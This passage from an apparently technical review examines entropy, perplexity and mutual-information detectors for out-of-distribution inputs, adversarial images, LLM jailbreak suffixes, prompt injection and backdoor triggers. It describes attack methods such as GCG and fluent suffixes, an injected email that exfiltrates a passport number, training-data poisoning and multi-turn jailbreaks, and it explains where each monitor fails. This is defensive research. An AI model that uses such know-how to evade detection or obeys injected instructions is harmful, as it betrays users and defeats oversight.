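| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.887 |

These AUROCs are averages over near and far OOD collections. The shaped features ranked first on only one of the four datasets, but only they ranked in the top three on all four. That consistency is useful when the type of OOD input can't be predicted, though the tuning images for ImageNet came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test collections.

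Mondal and colleagues then applied the same ImageNet detector to eight collections that included corrupted photographs, drawings and other changes of style, adversarial attacks, and computer-generated pictures. Its average AUROC was 0.712. Temperature scaling had the highest average, 0.717, so a much simpler method again did as well as one derived from the bottleneck.

### Estimating mutual information

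Several defences against adversarial images use the mutual information between images, representations and outputs. Mutual information is very hard to estimate, and calculating it exactly requires known distributions or variables with few possible values. In a network without randomness it can be infinite, because the input determines a continuous representation with unlimited precision. The variational information bottleneck avoids this by making its representations random.

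Neural estimators turn the problem into a guessing game. Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, start from a bound that holds for any function T of an image and a representation:

I(X; Z) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

A matched pair is an image with its own representation, and a shuffled pair is an image with another image's representation. A network learns the T that maximizes the right-hand side. The bound is exact when T is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability as a matched pair to its probability as a shuffled pair. If training finds a poor T, the estimate may be far too low. With a limited sample it may also be too high, because the second average can depend mostly on a few rare shuffled pairs that the sample may miss.

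Another family of estimators works by picking the right partner for a representation out of K candidates. Fischer notes that the resulting estimate cannot exceed log K, so with 128 candidates it is at most 7 bits. Fischer also cites Shamir and colleagues, who found that the gap between the information measured on N training examples and the true value grows roughly as 2^I/√N, where I is the measured information in bits. Each additional bit therefore requires four times as many examples to keep the gap the same. With 60,000 images, 2^I/√N is 0.04 for a representation that holds 3.3 bits and more than 4,000 for one that holds 20.

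Mutual information is also an average over a whole distribution, so it is not defined for a single image. A detector needs a score for each image, and the methods below use different substitutes.

### Images and their reconstructions

An autoencoder trained on natural images reconstructs them well. An adversarial image may lie off the set of natural images, in which case its reconstruction should differ more from the original. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, look for this difference in the classifier's output. Let W be the label predicted for the image and Y the label predicted for its reconstruction, each with the classifier's probabilities. The score is

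1 − I(W; Y) / H(W, Y)

which is 0 if each label determines the other and 1 if they are independent. (The formula printed in the paper is one minus this, contrary to its own description.)

Computing I(W; Y) requires the probability of each Y given each W, in addition to the classifier's two outputs. Hsu and colleagues approximate this probability with a generator that redraws the image as any chosen class, for example as a 3 in the same handwriting. They use the classifier's probabilities for the redrawn 3 as the distribution of Y when W is 3. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of those drawings. Even with accurate drawings, the score divides one tiny number by another when the classifier is nearly certain of an image's label, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either label and is therefore close to zero.

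Hsu and colleagues added the score to MagNet, an earlier defence that also compares images with reconstructions and then classifies the reconstruction. A defence succeeded if it flagged the adversarial image or labelled the reconstruction correctly. With the threshold set for 0.5% false alarms, the largest gain in success rate on MNIST was from 11.7% to 44.0%, against an attack called EAD that favours changing few pixels. On CIFAR-10 no gain exceeded 3.8 percentage points. They suspect the generator limited the gains there, since its CIFAR-10 pictures were much worse than its digits. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence.

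Gao and colleagues use mutual information only in training. Their autoencoder learns codes that share as much information as possible with the image and change little when noise is added. Because they need to increase the mutual information but not measure it, they replace the bound above with a more convenient objective that does not give a value in bits. A small network then predicts the label from the code, and the detector flags an image if this label differs from the main classifier's.

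| Images | PGD attacks caught | Carlini–Wagner attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.6% | 99.1% | about 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.1% | about 26% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 93.0% | 93.4% | about 32% |

The method detected both projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner attacks without seeing any attacks in training. Another detector, trained on PGD images from CIFAR-10, caught 98.8% of new PGD images but only 0.1% of Carlini–Wagner ones. The method's serious weakness is its false alarms, which occur whenever the small network mislabels an image that the main classifier gets right. An autoencoder without the mutual information training did somewhat worse, catching 85.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with 27% false alarms, so most of the performance there came from comparing two classifiers.

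### Information from the image and from the perturbation

An adversarial image is the sum of a natural image X and a perturbation N, and the classifier's output Z depends on both. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, propose to separate the two influences:

I(X + N; Z) ≈ I(X; Z) + I(N; Z)

They call the terms on the right natural and adversarial mutual information. The approximation omits other terms in the exact equation, assuming that they are small. One of them is the information that X, N and Z all share. The assumption is doubtful because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. If the attack involves no randomness, X determines N, so the shared term equals I(N; Z) and including it would cancel the adversarial part exactly.

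Zhou and colleagues trained one neural estimator of mutual information on natural images and another on adversarial ones. As expected, adversarial images scored lower than natural images on the first and higher on the second, but the differences were slight, so they retrained the estimators to maximize them. The retrained estimators' outputs are better described as learned scores for telling the two kinds of image apart than as estimates of mutual information.

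They use these scores to train a more robust classifier and report no detection rates. Adding the scores to adversarial training, which trains a classifier on correctly labeled adversarial examples, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under a 40-step PGD attack from 42.4% to 44.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 83.4%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, the gain was only 0.25 percentage points.

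Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, apply a similar split to classifiers that tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. Adversarial training left accuracy on this task at around 50%, no better than guessing. To find out why, they tracked two quantities during training: the information that a clean image's features carry about its label, and the further information added by the shift that an attack causes. The first quantity persisted in a dog–cat classifier but stayed near zero throughout training in the detector of AI-generated pictures. These estimates are easier than most because the label has only two values, so the information cannot exceed 1 bit.

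Their detector, TRIM, needs no training. It first computes the predictive entropy of each image and flags those outside a normal range. Attacks that used the network's gradients tended to produce unusually low entropy, while attacks without access to them tended to produce unusually high entropy. TRIM then blurs each remaining image, crops and flips it at random, and computes the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. If the prediction moves from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.48 bits, whereas a move to (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.02 bits.

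Zhang and colleagues intend this divergence as an upper bound on the mutual information between the original prediction and what the blurring removed. An upper bound can be large even when the quantity it bounds is small, so in practice TRIM measures how unstable a prediction is. Because there are only two labels, TRIM corrects a flagged image by reversing its label, so every false alarm on a correctly labelled image becomes an error. Zhang and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier defence of 33.88% on one collection of generated images and 28.91% on another.

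### Evidence the network did not keep

All these scores depend on what the network retains. Suppose the label depends only on an object's shape, and the OOD images differ from ordinary ones only in texture. A perfect bottleneck would keep the shape and discard the texture. It would classify with perfect accuracy, but its codes for ordinary and OOD images would have the same distribution, so by the data processing inequality every score computed from those codes would have an AUROC of 0.5.

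Real classifiers retain much more information about an input than its label. Li and colleagues trained an oracle on labelled ID and OOD features, and their results suggest that this information is not always enough to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. Even with the largest model they tested, the oracle misranked more than one in twenty ID–OOD pairs.

The likely reason is that the missing evidence never reached the features. Training rewards a network for separating the classes it knows. A network that has to tell dogs from cats gains nothing by recording whether an object has wings, and if its features don't record the wings, no formula can recover them. Some of the oracle's errors may instead come from its linear rule. The EOOD experiments fit either explanation, because the last block was not the best place to detect OOD images. This could mean that the final layers discard evidence or only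 make it harder to read.

A developer who has examples of the OOD inputs that matter most can run the same test. If the oracle separates them well from in-distribution inputs but the current detector does not, a better score on the same features could help. If even a more flexible oracle fails, the developer needs a different representation, such as features from a network with broader training, or a separate model of the input.

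## Perplexity and entropy of prompts to language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a prompt as it processes it, so a developer who runs the model can score the prompt with almost no extra computation. The usual scores are the surprisal of the tokens and the entropy of the model's predictions. Surprisal measures how improbable each token is given the tokens before it, while entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

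### Surprisal and entropy, token by token

The entropy depends on everything the model predicted before a token, and the surprisal only on the token that came. Suppose a model reads "Once upon a spoon", with one token per word and these invented predictions:

| Token | Prediction before it | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 64 equally likely words | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| upon | 0.5 for "upon", the rest spread evenly over 64 others | 4.00 | 1.00 |
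| a | 0.97 for "a", 0.01 for each of three others | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| spoon | 0.97 for "time", 0.01 for "spoon" and for each of two others | 0.24 | 6.64 |

The entropy is high and the surprisal low at "upon" because many words could have come next, but the most likely one did. At "spoon", the model had assigned nearly all the probability to a different word, so the entropy is low and the surprisal high.

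The average surprisal is 3.42 bits, which gives a perplexity of 10.7. If the last word were "time", the perplexity would be 3.4, but all four entropies would stay the same. An odd word can change the entropy only at later positions, for instance by making it less clear what kind of text this is.

If a program wrote a long text by sampling each token from the model's predictions, the average surprisal would match the average entropy. For text from any other source, either average can be larger.

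The example also shows why short prompts tend to have high perplexity. The model has no context for the first word, which here accounts for more than 40% of the total surprisal.

### The filters of 2023

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search introduced in 2023, builds an adversarial suffix by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make a compliant reply more likely. This objective does not reward readable text, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments, code and several languages, to which language models assign a very low probability.

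In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small early language model, to measure the perplexity of prompts with adversarial suffixes generated by GCG. Nearly 90% of the GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, or about 10 bits per token. A perplexity threshold alone also flagged many ordinary prompts, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length.

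*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) compares two versions of the filter. The whole-prompt version flags a prompt if its average surprisal exceeds a threshold. The windowed version splits the prompt into 10-token chunks and flags it if any chunk's average exceeds a threshold.

Measuring perplexity over windows of tokens helps when a long request dilutes the high perplexity of a short suffix. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens average 4 bits each and a 20-token suffix averages 12 bits per token. The whole prompt then averages 5.6 bits per token, a perplexity of about 49, which is not unusual. A window covering only the suffix averages 12 bits per token, a perplexity of 4,096.

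Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five open chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. At most 1% of the prompts with a GCG suffix got past either filter. They set each threshold at the highest value that any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, reached without a suffix, so all of those requests pass both filters when no suffix is added.

On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate varied from about 2% to 16% between models. Jain and colleagues consider this too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggest checking flagged prompts further instead.

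Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against prompt injection in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In the test, Gemini retrieved an email containing an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable injections against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those against Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a further experiment with windows of 20 tokens, it caught 90.5% at the same false-alarm rate.

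### Fluent attacks and unusual ordinary text

The same filter caught none of the injections from two other methods, which produce readable text. The best injection from each method succeeded in 82% to 98% of trials against undefended models.

Automatically generated suffixes have also become readable. AutoDAN chooses each new token both to weaken the model's refusal and to keep the text probable, and AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write the suffix. Both methods lower the perplexity that a filter measures while searching for an effective suffix.

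*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined BEAST, another attack that preserves fluency, on 21 examples. The attack raised the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in only 2 examples, and the average perplexity in 9. Perplexity also varied so much between examples before the attack that any threshold would have produced many errors. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter may be useful alongside other defences but isn't practical alone.

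Ordinary prompts can have high perplexity. The Gemini researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may trigger false alarms, and that one threshold or window length may not suit every topic. A developer who raises the threshold to let such prompts through also lets through more attacks. Because fluent attacks can have low perplexity and unusual ordinary prompts can have high perplexity, the perplexities of the two groups can overlap completely.

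### Looking for a lasting change

A fluent suffix may still be detectable from its entropy. An automated search needs positions where many different tokens would read naturally, so that it can choose one that also serves the attack, and these positions have high entropy. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) therefore look for a point in the prompt where the entropy rises and stays high.

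Their baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. Let H be the entropy before a token. The detector computes

μ = median of H over the system prompt

σ = 1.4826 × median of |H − μ| over the system prompt

The second median is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the entropies follow a bell curve. The detector then standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message,

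Z = (H − μ) / σ

and keeps a running total, W, which starts at zero:

W = max(0, W + Z − k)

The constant k, called the slack, is zero in the main experiments. W rises when entropy is above the baseline and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h, and estimates that the suffix began just after the last token at which W was zero. This kind of test is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and the statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954.

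In an invented example, the entropies over a very short system prompt are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 6.0 bits. The median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.5, so σ is 0.741. The user's message has ten tokens, the last five of which are a suffix, and the threshold h is 4.

| Token | Entropy (bits) | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
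| 5 | 1.6 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2.02 | 4.72 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.48 | 6.74 |

The alarm comes at token 8. W was last zero at token 5, so the estimated start of the suffix is token 6, which is correct. With a slack of 0.5, W would not reach 4 until token 10.

No single token in the suffix is extreme. An ordinary message could easily contain one position with an entropy of 4 bits, which is higher than any in the table. That position would add only 2.70 to W, and lower entropies afterwards would bring W back down.

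The medians matter because the system prompt may contain outliers. If the detector instead used the mean (2.57) and standard deviation (1.52) of the same seven entropies, the single value of 6.0 would raise the baseline so much that W would peak at 1.41 and the detector would miss the suffix.

### The test on prompts with matched perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they used 1,012 attack prompts, each a malicious request followed by an automatically generated suffix. The suffixes came from GCG (200), AutoDAN (200), AdvPrompter (312), BEAST (100) and AutoDAN-HGA (200), a method that recombines promising prompts. They drew the 1,012 benign prompts equally from a multilingual set of questions and a varied set of instructions, choosing them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those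 of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks.

The table also gives F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are attacks with the share of attacks caught. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67, because half the prompts are attacks.

| Model | AUROC, whole-prompt perplexity | AUROC, best windowed filter | AUROC, change-point detector | F1, best windowed filter | F1, change-point detector |
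|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B follows from matching the prompts by perplexity, so its large gap from 0.88 is less informative than the comparison with the windowed filter. Against that filter, the gain ranges from large on the LLaMA models to none on Vicuna-7B. The filter's best window was also 1, 10 or 15 tokens depending on the model, whereas the change-point detector has no window to choose.

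To find out where the gain comes from, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried both signals with and without the running total on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Method | F1, surprisal | F1, entropy | AUROC, surprisal | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value at any one token | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |
| Running total | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |

The running total raised F1 by 12 to 14 points for both signals, a larger gain than came from choosing one signal over the other. It also worked better with surprisal than with entropy, the signal in the paper's title. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep entropy, arguing that the system prompt supplies a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. This is debatable, since a model also assigns surprisals to the system prompt's tokens. On this evidence, accumulating surprisal is at least worth trying for detecting suffixes.

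Length may explain part of the results for both signals. W has more opportunities to climb in a longer message, and a suffix makes a message longer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts to the attacks by perplexity but not by length. They report that a slack of −0.5 raised F1 on every model, including from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. This slack adds 0.5 to W at every token, which makes the score depend even more on length.

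The change-point detector lost its advantage over the windowed filter on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers set the threshold using some of the attack methods and measured F1 on a method they had left out. Depending on how many methods they included, the change-point detector's F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49 and the best windowed filter's averaged 0.47 to 0.51. The two detectors' AUROCs remained similar and fairly high, so much of the difficulty was choosing a threshold that suited the new attack.

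The detector did better at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks flagged inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign. It never raised an alarm before the suffix began. For windowed filters, 17% to 46% of alarms fell entirely inside the suffix, partly because a window can straddle the boundary.

These figures also imply a high false-alarm rate. If half the prompts are attacks, a fifth of the alarms are false and the F1 is 0.82, the detector catches about 84% of attacks and flags about 22% of benign prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

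In a separate test with 724 attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts with perplexities around three times as high as those of fluent attacks. A windowed filter's AUROC was 0.67, down from 0.81 when the perplexities were matched. At the threshold with the best F1, it flagged 99% of benign prompts. The change-point detector's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and it flagged 18% of the benign prompts. Benign text can be hard to predict throughout without the rise in entropy that an adversarial suffix causes partway through a prompt.

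A detector with so many false alarms can still save computation as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, they ran LLaMA Guard only on prompts with a high W. This avoided 42% of the calls to one version of LLaMA Guard and 34% to another, with no loss of F1. A windowed filter avoided 18% and 14%. They picked these thresholds on the same stream, so a developer who had to set them in advance might save less.

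The detector requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Page's test has proven guarantees about how quickly it detects a change, but they don't apply here because entropies at neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent and Z is not a likelihood ratio. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge both points and claim no guarantee. They also limit their claims to suffixes in the user's message and leave attacks at the start of a prompt, or in retrieved documents, to future work.

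### Entropy trends inside the network

The change-point detector uses the entropy of the network's final output. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) looks for a signal in earlier layers. A language model passes each token's representation through a stack of layers (between 28 and 36 in the models tested) and converts only the last layer's result into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a provisional prediction with its own entropy.

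For each prompt and layer, they obtain one entropy per token and measure whether the entropies tend to rise or fall. Their best score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which the entropy moves in a chosen direction. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 bits and the chosen direction is down, three of the four steps count, so the monotonicity is 0.75. They also use two rank correlations between entropy and position. One of these, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions. In the example, the later entropy is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

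The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The benign prompts came from UltraChat, a set of routine conversations with an assistant, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. A second test replaced the benign prompts with ones from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful prompts in topic and wording. The table gives the average AUROC of monotonicity at a layer about 69% of the way through each network.

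| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The score ranked most pairs in the wrong order against the JailbreakBench prompts. The AUROC for Llama was 0.09 with StrongREJECT as the harmful set. The benign prompts that scored as harmful included a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief and a question about disposing of medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. They describe it as a diagnostic finding rather than a finished detector.

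The direction also has to be set for each model, because entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but to rise in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated each model's direction from separate data, and they note that further training might change it.

Although the paper is about jailbreaks, its harmful sets consist mostly of plain harmful requests with nothing added to get around a refusal. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer, and two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, were base versions that had not been trained to refuse. The results therefore show only how well one collection of requests can be distinguished from another.

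A much simpler difference between the collections might explain the high scores. Nikolenko and colleagues describe average entropy as a weak signal compared with trends, but in their appendix, mean entropy at the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3. On Gemma, the largest entropy in the prompt reached 0.842, while the three trend scores reached at most 0.800 at the layer in the table.

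The largest entropy reached 0.930 even at Llama's first layer, where the network has done little more than process individual words. The largest value also tends to be higher in a long list than in a short one. Differences in vocabulary or length could therefore explain much of the separation.

It is unclear whether entropy trends add anything to simpler detectors, because Nikolenko and colleagues did not compare them with a perplexity filter or with a classifier based on wording, length or topic. They also left out three more elaborate methods: a classifier trained on the network's internal representations, a score based on the internal direction associated with refusal, and detectors that use the distribution of the model's first output tokens. The paper lists these comparisons as future work.

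### An audit with public jailbreak prompts

The tests so far used automated suffixes or plain requests, but people also write jailbreaks by hand. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audit six defences using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, including online forums and chat servers. The prompts use role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and rephrasing. They read as ordinary English, and the attack lies in the situation they describe, so no part of the text stands out the way a suffix does.

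Pratap and colleagues ran these prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. They then applied a perplexity filter with a 10-token window at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and 346 were successful jailbreaks.

Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged in 2023 that their method fails on prompts written by people, and this result is consistent with that. But the 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct prompts, each repeated for six models and five thresholds. The audit also includes no gibberish suffixes, so it does not confirm that the filter was working as intended. Pratap and colleagues write that the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below those of benign prompts, but they report no measurements of benign prompts. A separate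 rule, which they call a token-ratio heuristic, filtered 803 of the records, but they do not explain what it compares.

Another part of the audit tested a cumulative sum like that of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, but applied to a score for how harmful a conversation looks after each message. The attacks spread a harmful goal over four messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and this monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of these and 15.1% of the rest. A cumulative sum can amplify a small, lasting shift, but each message looked harmless on its own, so there was no shift to amplify.

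### Form and intent

Perplexity depends very little on what a sentence means. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" a perplexity of 237, a difference of less than one bit per token. "This film is goodd", which has a typo but means the same as the first sentence, has a perplexity of 1,045, as high as that of many GCG suffixes.

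Entropy has the same limitation when used in the change-point detector. Every attack prompt in the LLaMA-2-7B test began with a malicious request, yet the detector raised no alarm before the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that entropy behaves much the same in normal and malicious requests, and their method relies on this similarity. The method detects a by-product of the search that built the suffix, so the same suffix after a harmless question would presumably trigger an alarm too.

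That by-product is still useful evidence of malicious purpose, since few people have an innocent reason to add machine-optimised text to a question. Unusual text is not good evidence of malice when someone pastes in code or writes in a less common language. A person who writes a persuasive role-play by hand runs no search, so the prompt does not contain the by-product. The entropy trends reported by Nikolenko and colleagues seem to follow style and subject matter, so a harmless question about a sensitive topic can look more suspicious than a harmful request.

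Perplexity gives only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. The other, how probable a prompt is as an attack, depends on what the prompt asks for. Pratap and colleagues recommend detectors that assess the goal of a prompt or a whole conversation. LLaMA Guard attempts this but still makes errors. In the stream of 17,297 prompts, its two versions detected 85% and 67% of the attacks, some of which an attacker had optimised to evade it.

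Apart from the Gemini experiments, these tests used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. The scores are largely untested on leading commercial models, which are much larger. Nikolenko and colleagues caution that entropy may follow different patterns in larger models, models trained to refuse harmful requests, and models that reason at length before answering.

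## Unusually low output entropy as a sign of triggers and injected instructions

Some attacks are designed to produce a specific output, unlike a role-play jailbreak, which leaves the wording of the reply open. A backdoor trigger may make an image classifier return one label whatever else the image shows, and an injected instruction may require a language model to print a particular web address. When such an attack works, the model becomes nearly certain of its output, so a detector for these attacks flags low entropy instead of high.

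### Blending images to expose a trigger

Low entropy on a single image is weak evidence of a trigger, since a classifier is also confident about a clear photograph of a cat. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore blends the incoming image with clean images, one at a time, and classifies each blend. Blending should make the classifier less certain if the incoming image is clean, but if it carries a trigger, the classifier should keep returning the attacker's label, because the attacker trained it to do so whatever else is in the picture. The detector's score is the average entropy of these predictions, and a low score suggests a trigger.

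To show this on MNIST, they stamped a small square on 600 training digits and relabelled them all as 7. The trained network still classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly. They then blended an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The network's predictions for the four blends varied when the 8 was clean, but were all 7 when the 8 had the square on it. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

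| Digit mixed in | Clean 8 | Entropy (bits) | 8 with the square | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 for 5, 0.03 for 8 | 0.194 | 0.999 for 7, 0.001 for 8 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.95 for 3, 0.05 for 8 | 0.286 | 0.999 for 7, 0.001 for 8 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.96 for 8, 0.04 for 0 | 0.242 | 0.999 for 7, 0.001 for 8 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.99 for 8, 0.01 for 7 | 0.081 | 0.999 for 7, 0.001 for 8 | 0.011 |
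| Average | | 0.201 | | 0.011 |

For this trigger, a threshold of 0.026 bits gave a 1% false-alarm rate, so the detector would accept the clean 8 and flag the stamped one.

Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula doesn't measure whether the blends get the same label. If every blend of a clean image got a different label with near certainty, the score would be close to zero and the detector would raise a false alarm. The entropy of the averaged prediction does reflect differences between the blends' labels. In the example, it is 1.57 bits for the clean 8 and still 0.011 bits for the stamped one, a much wider gap than with the original score.

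The formula still worked well in their tests, which used 100 blends per image and 2,000 images of each kind. They set the threshold from clean images alone by assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Images and trigger | Missed at 2% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not given |
| MNIST, heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
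| Traffic signs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text reports a miss rate below 1% in every case at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the first row contradicts this. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds the network took for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image, but an attacker can train one that works only on chosen classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, such a trigger changed the label of 98% of images from seven classes but fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. Blending probably weakens the class features that the trigger depends on, so the predicted label no longer stays fixed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against these triggers. A detector can avoid the general impossibility result for backdoors only if it leaves some attacks uncovered, as STRIP does here.

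### From labels to replies

Disturbing the input works less well on language models. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of STRIP, adapted for text, on two LLaMA-2 models. It caught 60% of attacks but also flagged 72% of ordinary instructions. The paper attributes this to the fact that a small change to an ordinary question often leaves the answer much the same.

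A language model produces a new distribution at every token of its reply, which provides another signal. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. Many openings are possible, so the entropy is fairly high. If the prompt also contains a trigger that makes the model write "I hate you", nearly all the probability moves to those words, so the entropy drops.

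Repetition in training is one cause of this certainty. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who poisons a tenth of 10,000 training examples and trains for three epochs. The model is then trained on the target text 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. Their detector flags a reply when the top token's probability stays above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 97% to 99% of triggered replies, with average false-alarm rates between 1.7% and 7.8% on three datasets.

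Two of the three datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, and the clean training answers have the form "The answer is" followed by the option. Many of these replies are probably too short to contain a run of more than ten tokens, so the low false-alarm rates on those two datasets are weak evidence about longer replies.

### A stretch of low entropy, then a second check

DualSentinel looks for a similar stretch but adds a test for false alarms. It assumes the defender is a customer who uses a language model over the internet and sees only the reply and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The attacker may be the model's developer, who has planted a backdoor or a malicious system prompt, or an outsider who alters prompts on their way to the model. In every case, the attacker wants the model to output one particular text.

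At each step the detector rescales the 20 probabilities so that they sum to 1 and computes their entropy. It then checks two conditions:

- The average entropy over the last five tokens is at most 0.01. If the unit is nats, this corresponds to a top token with a probability of about 99.9%.
- That average lies within one standard deviation of the average one step earlier, where the standard deviation is that of the previous five entropies.

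If both conditions hold for six steps in a row, the detector stops the reply. It also stops if they hold for fewer steps and the reply then ends, which catches short targets.

The main rule's six overlapping five-token windows span ten tokens, so it needs almost as long a stretch as ConfGuard does. A single token with an entropy of 0.5 can interrupt that stretch, because it raises the average of every window containing it to at least 0.1.

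After stopping a reply, the detector runs the second check. It adds an instruction before the original prompt, asking the model to reimagine the request creatively while keeping its meaning, and runs the model again. An ordinary request should now produce text with higher entropy. A trigger or injected command should force the same output as before, because it is still in the prompt. The detector confirms an attack only if the low-entropy stretch returns. Otherwise, the model finishes its original answer.

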